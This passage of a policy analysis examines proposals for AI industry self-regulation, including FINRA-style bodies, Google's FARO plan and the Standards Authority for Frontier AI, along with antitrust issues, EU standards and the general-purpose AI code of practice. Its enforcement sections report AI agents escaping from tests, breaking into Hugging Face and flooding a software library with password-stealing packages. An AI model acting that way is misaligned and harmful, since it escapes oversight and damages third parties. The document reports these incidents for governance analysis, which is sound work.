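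This arrangement solves the free-rider problem because a broker that dislikes the rules can't leave and keep trading, and one that breaks them can lose its whole business. The SEC can also change the rules, which at least in principle addresses the objection that private rules lack accountability.

Self-regulation of brokers has still failed badly at times. In 1994 researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade artificially high. The brokers' self-regulator at the time had not stopped this, and the SEC responded by requiring more public representation on the self-regulator's board. FINRA also failed to uncover the fraud of Bernie Madoff, who ran a well-known brokerage. According to Thomas, the SEC has repeatedly compared self-regulation with the alternatives and concluded that self-regulation's expertise,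 flexibility and lower cost outweigh the known risk of capture. But the SEC has an interest in that conclusion, because without FINRA it would have to do the work itself.

An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members instead of 3,000. Thomas thinks this would make oversight easier, because a fraudster could not go unnoticed among so few members, but he acknowledges that it would also concentrate power. FINRA can expel a small broker without most customers noticing. A body that suspended OpenAI's main model would cut off a great many users and might lose much of its own income.

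### What an AI body would lack without a statute

FINRA's strength comes from federal law, so if developers set up a similar body by agreement, they could copy its board and committees but few of its powers.

| | FINRA | An AI body without a statute |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Compulsory | Voluntary, and a member can leave |
| **Funding** | Compulsory fees | Contributions that members have agreed to pay |
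| **Rules** | Binding, under SEC supervision | Binding only as far as a contract makes them so |
| **Examination** | A legal right to see firms' records | Whatever access members grant |
| **Heaviest sanction** | Permanent exclusion from the business | Expulsion from the body, after which the company can go on selling its models |
| **Appeal** | To the SEC and then a federal court | To whatever panel the body sets up |
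| **Antitrust** | Protection for rules made under SEC supervision | No special protection |

INPO's record suggests that a voluntary body can sometimes do without these powers, but INPO could rely on the fact that nuclear operators need insurance and a federal licence to run a reactor. Frontier developers need neither to release a model in the United States.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that Congress has used self-regulatory organisations outside the SEC's supervision as well, for futures trading, horse racing and the reliability of the electricity grid. Fortune (2026) therefore overstates the SEC's position when it describes it as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to such organisations. None of these laws covers AI, and assigning AI companies to the SEC would not by itself give the SEC power over their models.

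As a temporary substitute, Thomas proposes that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed the body's standards. This would make membership more valuable, although a developer with enough private customers could still refuse to join.

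### From the Frontier Model Forum to Google's plan

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to develop and share safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. The Forum places very light duties on its members and can't order them to test a model or delay its release. Elon Musk's xAI had not joined when Thomas made his first proposal in April 2026.

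Thomas wanted Congress to turn the Forum into a supervised self-regulatory organisation that every large developer would have to join. In his main example, a developer whose new model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk has to run further tests and submit the results before release. If it releases the model without doing so, the Forum can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the Forum does nothing, the government can go to court.

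In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the idea and named the body a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. A frontier model would be defined as one trained with 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California's SB 53, until experts could replace that definition with a test of what models can do. The board would include independent directors and industry representatives, and an agency such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department would supervise the FARO.

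Google's plan is less strict than the comparison with FINRA implies. At first, auditors would check only whether a developer had followed its own published framework. They would do this once a year, using a standard set of documents such as model cards. The company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Checks on the models themselves would begin once the FARO had adopted standards for them.

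Google justifies the confidentiality on the grounds that a report might reveal security weaknesses or trade secrets. That is a fair reason to withhold parts of a report, but Responsible Care also kept individual results from the public, and its members had little to fear from a bad result. Tech Policy Press raises a different concern, that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. For example, a frontier model would be defined by its ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but not by its ability to escape its developer's control.

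### Hassabis's essay and the Treasury plan

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, went further in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Under his proposal, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States, wherever they came from and whether or not their weights were public. The tests would cover dangerous knowledge, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

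Hassabis expects "Frontier Lab" status to carry prestige, the kind of benefit that club theory predicts. But prestige would mainly attract companies to the voluntary stage. The power to keep a failing model off the market would require a law.

Other developers were broadly in favour. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all wanted independent testing before release and a single American system instead of separate state laws. They differed on how much power the tester should have. OpenAI's June blueprint would make federal evaluation compulsory, but according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the evaluator could not block a release.

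Days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar plan. The report, which Claims Journal reprinted as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), described an independent regulator that would answer to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal, but President Trump had not yet seen it. AI companies would help set the standards, as would Wall Street firms that were worried about cyberattacks. Officials hoped to replace the improvised restrictions the government had imposed on Anthropic and OpenAI that summer, which both companies considered excessive.

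The plan left most practical questions open, including who would pay and what the tests would involve. It also faced opposition from within Trump's circle. His adviser David Sacks blamed the success of a new Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, partly on Americans pushing for government approval of models, who he said were tying the country "in knots".

### Designing a body that its members can't control

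The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) compares industry funding to banks paying the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A majority of public governors helps but may not be enough, because their interests can shift over time towards those of the industry. As a remedy, the article proposes that money from outside the industry pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment.

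Thomas would instead collect the money from companies that sell computing power, which would pass on the cost to all their customers. No single developer could then threaten to stop paying. Members would elect the industry's governors together, because a board with one seat per company would grow too large and let each company defend its own interests. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A new governor would need majority support from both groups, which should keep out anyone either side considers a puppet but would also let the industry block an independent candidate who seems too strict.

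A self-regulator may also write a few rules and then stop. Thomas's supervisor could therefore demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body's response was inadequate. The enforcement pyramid for whole industries relies on the same threat.

The Council on Foreign Relations article identifies two further problems that FINRA never had to solve. A body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. There is also no settled science of testing these models, so a certificate may be out of date as soon as a developer changes the model. Better governance would not help with either problem, but a permanent technical staff might.

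### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

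Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies originally wanted federal supervision, but changed course after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They now plan an industry body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is expected to set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and to certify outside auditors. The companies had considered several well-known people for chief executive, but nobody had set out what the body could do to a member that broke its rules.

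By early December the companies had not announced a launch or a chief executive. The signatories of the Accord have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, so they may choose auditors before there is an Authority to certify them.

The plan has FINRA's industry funding and expertise but not its compulsory membership or public supervisor. That makes it look more like Responsible Care, though because there are only three founders, each has more to lose from the others' mistakes than a typical chemical company had. Independent inspections, grades that every member's chief executive sees and a serious penalty would bring it closer to INPO. The companies could write all three into a contract without waiting for Congress. If they don't, the chemical industry's record gives little reason to expect that membership will make a careless developer more careful.

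### Whether the industry should write the rules at all

Many critics object to industry control itself. Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate on 16 September. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), asks Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. It also calls for compulsory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further than federal law. The signatories argue that developers have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that under a voluntary system companies decide how much to disclose.

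Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition for customers and investors is making AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it down. Smaller competitors have a more direct grievance. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who would write them. He accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

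Thomas answers some of these objections. He argues that the industry can capture any regulator and that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, so a formal process with public comment would be an improvement. He doubts that safety rules would keep out newcomers, since a company that can spend billions of dollars on computing can afford to comply. Congress could in theory give a government agency the same speed and expertise, but it has never let civil servants earn roughly $1 million a year, his benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay.

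These replies support a body that a government agency supervises and can overrule. They offer much less support for the Standards Authority, which has no supervisor and no duty to consult the public. The argument about newcomers is also weaker than it looks, because a rule can favour established companies without costing much, for example by requiring a test that suits their models or by giving their staff the first look at a competitor's product.

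In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating AI somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with government officials able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed safety standards. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) adds that he wanted compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He expanded the plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also proposes placing outside evaluators inside companies and limiting how fast AI can be used to build its successors.

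His argument rests partly on speed, since industry bodies and legislatures can take months or years to agree, while AI may create new dangers sooner. A public authority can also bind a developer that refuses to join an industry body, and it has no revenue at stake when it stops a release. Amodei still sees a place for voluntary action, and describes a "race to the top" in which recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and those companies then become interested in copying it. This may work for practices that engineers admire and that don't cost too much, but it is less likely to make a company give up a profitable release.

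Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some critics had already warned in June that strict rules would lock in Anthropic's lead. Others think the plan is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026), has proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a ban as impossible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

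It is reasonable to suspect that Anthropic would benefit, but that suspicion applies at least as strongly to an industry body whose rules Anthropic would help to write. A government veto has a different weakness, which is that officials can use such a power without clear criteria, as the restrictions of summer 2026 showed. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a regulator's decisions may follow the politics of the day. For this reason, he would protect the self-regulator's board from removal, but let its supervisor suspend a model after a major violation. Either body could then stop a dangerous model, though each might leave the decision to the other.

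### When a safety agreement becomes a cartel

Any agreement among rivals also has to comply with antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can usually share safety research or agree on a testing method, because customers gain and each company remains free to compete. An agreement to release fewer products or to release them later is much riskier, because it restricts supply, which is how cartels raise prices.

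Under antitrust law, an industry body cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition is unsafe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could change that.

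Consumers made a similar argument against AI developers on 18 September 2026, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying subscribers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. Their main evidence is that on 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed it the same day. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

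According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not object if a company slows down on its own or asks Congress for regulation. The 1978 decision supports their argument, but they may have more trouble proving that there was an agreement, because praising a rival's essay does not commit a company to delay anything. Courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, and Amodei spent much of his essay asking for such rules.

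Amodei had foreseen the problem. In his essay, he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", even if officials took no part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work on safety. Both could be right, because developers probably don't need a waiver to compare test methods or warn each other about an attack, but they have good reason to want one before agreeing how long to delay their next models.

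Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and suppress competition. His concern has some basis in the history of industry standards. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring filled a standards meeting with their supporters to vote down plastic pipes, and the Supreme Court later ruled that the manufacturer of the plastic pipes could hold them liable. An exemption for AI safety would need to specify which subjects companies could discuss and let someone else check their agreements.

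A supervised self-regulator would offer that check. Thomas notes that brokers compete but can follow common FINRA rules without antitrust liability, because Congress created the system and the SEC oversees it. The Standards Authority has no such protection. Its standards for testing and incident reports may be fairly safe from antitrust claims, particularly if smaller developers can help write them and each company still decides when to release its models. The coordinated slowdown in Hassabis's plan would be the hardest part to defend in court, so lawyers may advise the founders to leave it out.

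## Technical standards and codes of practice that the law relies on

The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would write standards that no law mentions. Other private standards have legal force even though following them is voluntary. In the European Union, a toy maker that follows the relevant standard is presumed to meet the legal safety requirements it covers, unless shown otherwise. The EU uses the same method in part of its AI Act, and postponed some of the Act when the standards were late.

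### From proposal to published standard

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and each country has one vote. A standard usually takes about three years:

1. A national body, a committee or an organisation with formal links to one proposes the standard. A company has to persuade one of them to do this for it. Work starts if two-thirds of the active members that vote agree, and if at least four or five of them offer experts.
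2. The experts write a first text in a working group.
3. The national bodies comment on successive drafts until they reach consensus. They don't have to be unanimous, but no important group may still be firmly opposed on a major point.
4. All the national bodies have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the active members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
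5. If the draft then needs technical changes, the members vote once more on the final text.

ISO and IEC get their money from membership fees and sales of standards, and they do not pay the experts who write them. Their employers cover salaries and travel, which a large company can afford for years but a small charity usually can't.

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of the two organisations. They develop standards in similar stages, but larger countries' votes count for more, and every member has to adopt the finished standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can request a standard and pay part of the cost. It also funds groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, which can join the discussions but not vote.

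### Why some countries' companies win

A company that first hears of a standard when the 12-week vote begins can object to the text but will rarely get it rewritten. Büthe and Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* starts from this point to explain whose preferences prevail. Most European countries have one national body at the top of an orderly set of industry committees, so companies hear of proposals quickly and can pass a common position back to that body. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, and ANSI, which represents the country at ISO, has little authority over them.

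Büthe and Mattli surveyed American and European companies about when they usually learned of a proposed product standard and how often they managed to influence it. European companies tended to hear earlier and to succeed more often. In a second survey, on accounting standards, American companies did better. The institutions in accounting are the reverse of those for product standards. One American body, backed by the SEC, writes the national accounting rules, while each European country had its own.

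The comparison between the two fields is the strongest evidence, because it counts against the simpler idea that the richest country gets its way everywhere. The survey answers are weaker on their own, since companies were judging their own success. The finding suggests that American AI developers' technical lead will not automatically win them arguments in a standards committee. But a multinational company can join the national standards bodies of several European countries through its subsidiaries, and so have employees in more than one delegation.

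### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Under the method the EU has used since 1985, legislators write general requirements, such as that a toy must not endanger children, and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities must assume its product meets the legal requirement unless they can show otherwise. A company may ignore the standard, but must then prove compliance another way.

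CEN and CENELEC cannot create this presumption themselves. The European Commission explains that it first checks whether a finished standard reflects the law, and that the presumption applies only once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that such standards are part of EU law. In 2024 the Court decided that the public had an overriding interest in free access to four of them, on toys and nickel, which standards bodies had been selling.

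Trade law also gives standards force, because the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. In 2002 Peru used this provision against an EU rule that allowed only one European species of fish to be sold as preserved sardines. An international food standard allowed other species, including Peru's, and the EU lost. A country whose AI rules depart from ISO standards could face a similar complaint, although the agreement covers goods and may not apply to a model that customers use over the internet.

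Courts can also use a standard to decide whether a company took reasonable care. Following the standard helps the company's case but doesn't settle it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case, two coal barges sank in a storm because the tugs towing them had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the tugs' owners liable in 1932 because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Legislators can give companies that follow a standard firmer protection. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

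A body that sets a careless standard can occasionally be liable too. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks for not recommending an available screening test in 1984. The test might have prevented a patient from catching HIV from a transfusion.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what it leaves out

ISO and IEC published their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It describes a management system for a company that develops or uses AI. The company's leaders must adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what. The company then assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, compares its safeguards with a list of 38 controls, and justifies any it leaves out. It must also audit itself regularly and correct any problems it finds. An outside certifier can confirm that the company meets these requirements,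 and accreditation is supposed to show that the certifier is competent. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

The standard is a form of management-based regulation, like the toxic-chemical plans in Massachusetts. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and chooses which parts of its business the certificate will cover. The standard does not list dangerous capabilities, prescribe tests or specify when a company should hold a model back. The same requirements apply to a frontier model developer and a firm that sells a recipe chatbot. Critics of ISO 9001, an older standard for quality management, say a factory could be certified for consistently making a product that doesn't work, such as concrete life jackets.

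The certificate still has some value because it means that somebody was responsible for each risk and that there are records, which investigators would want after an accident. But two developers could hold identical certificates even if one is far more thorough than the other in testing whether its models could help with biological weapons.

The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's scientists, called for standards that apply to individual AI systems and deal with risks to people's health, safety and rights. European committees therefore could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and had to write their own quality-management standard.

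### Why Europe's AI standards are late

These standards are for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. For example, the Act requires such a system to be "appropriately" accurate, and the standards are meant to explain how a company can show this. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing them.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards by April 2025 |
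| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC warn that the work will run into 2026 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The Commission makes a new request, with a deadline of August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the rules for high-risk systems |

The deadlines come from a timeline published by the Council of the EU, and the first warning comes from Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (2025). Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, gives two main reasons for the delay. JTC 21 is one of the largest and most varied European standards committees in memory, so consensus takes time, and the Commission had asked for standards in areas with no established practice to write down.

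Under the emergency measures, a small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS notes that the measures also removed some stages before publication, and that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. That is a serious drawback, because broad agreement is the main justification for letting a private committee write the standards.

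JTC 21 has adopted some international standards, for instance on AI terminology, but these do not give companies the presumption of conformity they are waiting for. The committee's quality-management standard went out for public comment in October 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) still expected the standards for high-risk systems in the last quarter of 2026, after which the Commission has to review them.

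The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, and companies would have had to follow them without the standards meant to explain them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes how the EU therefore separated the AI amendments from a larger package of digital legislation and passed them quickly. The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to the law firm Cooley. Rules for uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI inside certain regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

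Nobody has shown that any company slowed the committee down on purpose. But the unfinished standard delayed a law that many companies had lobbied against, which gave them a reason not to hurry the next standard.

### Who sits on the committee

Most members of JTC 21 work for companies or consultancies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted 143 members in January 2025 and put this share at 55 percent. Gardhouse and colleagues also describe the membership as drawn largely from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but they often lack the money or don't know they can.

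These figures show who took part. Finding out whose wording ended up in the text would require access to the drafts, and outsiders have had little. According to the AI Standards Hub, people who wanted to follow the work closely needed access to committee meetings or had to piece it together from minutes and draft programmes. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, has taken up a case from a complainant who had questioned the Commission about the transparency of CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21. The committee has since set up a group to bring in underrepresented participants, but it will not pay their salaries.

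### How thirteen experts wrote a code for general-purpose AI

Frontier models fall under a different part of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI models. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Legislators added these rules late, after ChatGPT appeared, and the Commission has not requested a harmonised standard for them. The Act lets developers rely on a code of practice until a standard exists. The idea came from France, Germany and Italy, which had opposed binding rules for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation".

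The drafting began in July 2024. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, appointed thirteen unpaid experts to write the text. According to the Commission, more than 1,400 people took part, and the experts worked through three rounds of consultation, over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. They finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the rules took effect.

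Unlike a standards committee, the experts did not need consensus, so they could keep a rule that most participants disliked. But developers had an advantage because they met the experts in separate workshops, while most other participants had only large plenary meetings and written comments. Gardhouse and two colleagues report concerns that this gave American developers too much influence over the final text. One of those colleagues, Amin Oueslati, had helped raise the concerns in the press. The Act gives developers the leading role, and there is a practical case for this because they know the technology best and only they can sign the code.

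### What the safety chapter requires

The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers of general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for those whose models carry systemic risk. It takes a developer through these steps:

1. The developer gives the AI Office a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce risks, much like a frontier safety policy.
2. For each model, it looks for systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
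3. It tests the model in ways that bring out its full abilities, including with the tools an AI agent would use. Independent outside evaluators take part.
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, using tiers based on what the model can do and a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, it restricts the model or does not release it, adds safeguards and starts the assessment again.
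6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, then monitors the model in use and reports serious incidents.

This goes further than SB 53, which does not require outside evaluators, and further than OpenAI's own framework, which does not track harmful manipulation.

The developer still makes the main decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the code calls for measures that are "appropriate" or "state of the art", but the developer chooses and justifies them. The code lists possible safeguards for AI agents, such as ways of identifying them, but makes none compulsory. The developer also decides what level of risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that decision but has no fixed limit to compare it with.

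### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

About 26 companies signed the code at the start. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that the copyright chapter went too far (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Meta refused to sign any of it and said the code restricted innovation (Kroet, 2025). No leading Chinese developer is on the Commission's list.

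Although Meta refused to sign the code, it must still comply with the law. The European Commission says that a developer that has not signed must show by other means that it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the code, and it can take this into account when it sets a fine.

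Signing the code, however, gives a developer less legal protection than complying with a harmonised standard. Under the Act, only compliance with a standard gives a presumption of conformity, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code does too. Developers may rely on a code to "demonstrate compliance", but the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the Act. The Commission could also give the code "general validity" across the EU, which might leave developers no other way to show that they comply, but it has not done so.

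The maximum fine for a developer of a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation. If that company thought it had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the expected fine could still be as much as €60 million.

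### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for the first year. During that year it promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. Companies knew a year ahead when the Commission would be able to move from persuasion to sanctions, which is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. The EU also has the middle levels of the enforcement pyramid that the American federal government lacks.

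The European Commission has few people to use its enforcement powers under the AI Act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the unit, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The Commission faced political pressure from both sides. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an NGO that wanted the Commission to act early because the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". President Trump had just accused the EU of robbing American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

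The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. A developer that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative before these requests.

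By October the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. This raised the question of whether the Act applies to a model still being tested. Some lawyers think it covers only models on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. No court has ruled on this.

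The duty to report such incidents is just as uncertain, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to property, but this seems to mean physical objects, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face damaged none. The Commission's guidelines and the code both add serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI, which had signed the code, reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It did not report that in May its agents had flooded a public library of software with hundreds of packages, some of them designed to steal passwords. The voluntary code may therefore have filled a gap in the statute, but only for an incident that would have become widely known anyway.

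Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in a November interview that the AI Office had received incident reports but did not have the full picture, and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). On 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it also asked how they had changed their safety practices. The newsletter describes an open letter in which NGOs, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about their own models, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare.

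In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was studying the replies. It has been far slower than the American officials who forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June, but the companies could read in advance which steps it might take, and in what order.

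### How the disinformation code entered EU law

An earlier code began as a set of voluntary promises that later acquired legal consequences. In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a Code of Practice on Disinformation, which they had largely written themselves. They promised, for example, to label political advertising and close fake accounts. When the Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it found that companies applied it unevenly and that nobody could measure the results. With the Commission's guidance, the signatories produced a stricter version in 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures.

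Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, and following a recognised code is one way to show that they have done so. Refusing to take part without a good explanation can count against a platform. The Commission recognised the disinformation code in February 2025, and since July 2025 the platforms' compulsory yearly audits have covered their commitments under it.

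The companies could foresee that the code would gain legal force, and several of them reduced their commitments. Twitter left the code in May 2023. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube. Democracy Reporting International, an NGO, found that the large platforms' commitments fell by 31 percent between 2022 and 2025.

The AI code had stronger legal backing from the start, because the duties in the AI Act apply whether or not a developer signs. The companies also did not write it themselves. But signatories can withdraw at any time, and the Commission has to invite them to sign each new version. The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years. If it tightens the safety chapter after the 2026 incidents, some developers may choose to prove compliance in their own way, as Meta has to.

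### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Many lawyers object that relying on technical standards hands political choices to people nobody elected. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making and had little experience of fundamental rights. Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects 8 percent of qualified men and 11 percent of qualified women. An engineer can say how to measure the gap and how large a sample makes the figure reliable, but has no special authority to decide whether a gap of three percentage points is tolerable, because that depends on what a society thinks it owes job applicants.

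Defenders reply that elected legislators still set the goals. The Commission checks each standard before it has legal effect, and can write "common specifications" itself if the committees fail. They also argue that Parliament could not have written test methods for systems that change every few months, and that without standards every company would interpret words like "appropriate" for itself, with even less outside scrutiny.

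The reply works well for methods of measurement but less well for limits, because the standards often don't set any. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the planned standard on accuracy covers how to measure it but not how accurate a system must be. The code of practice likewise leaves each developer to decide which risks from its models are acceptable. Legislators passed the choice to a committee or a group of experts, who passed it on to the companies. A company that profits from releasing a model is badly placed to make that choice.

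Legislators could keep that choice for themselves without writing any test methods. EU law already sets the maximum amount of lead in a toy, for example, while a standard explains how to measure it. This would be harder for frontier AI, because the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon can't yet be measured as reliably as the amount of lead in a toy. But legislators could at least specify which test results rule out a release. Having the Commission check the finished standard is a weak substitute, because companies will have waited years for it by then and a refusal would postpone the law again.

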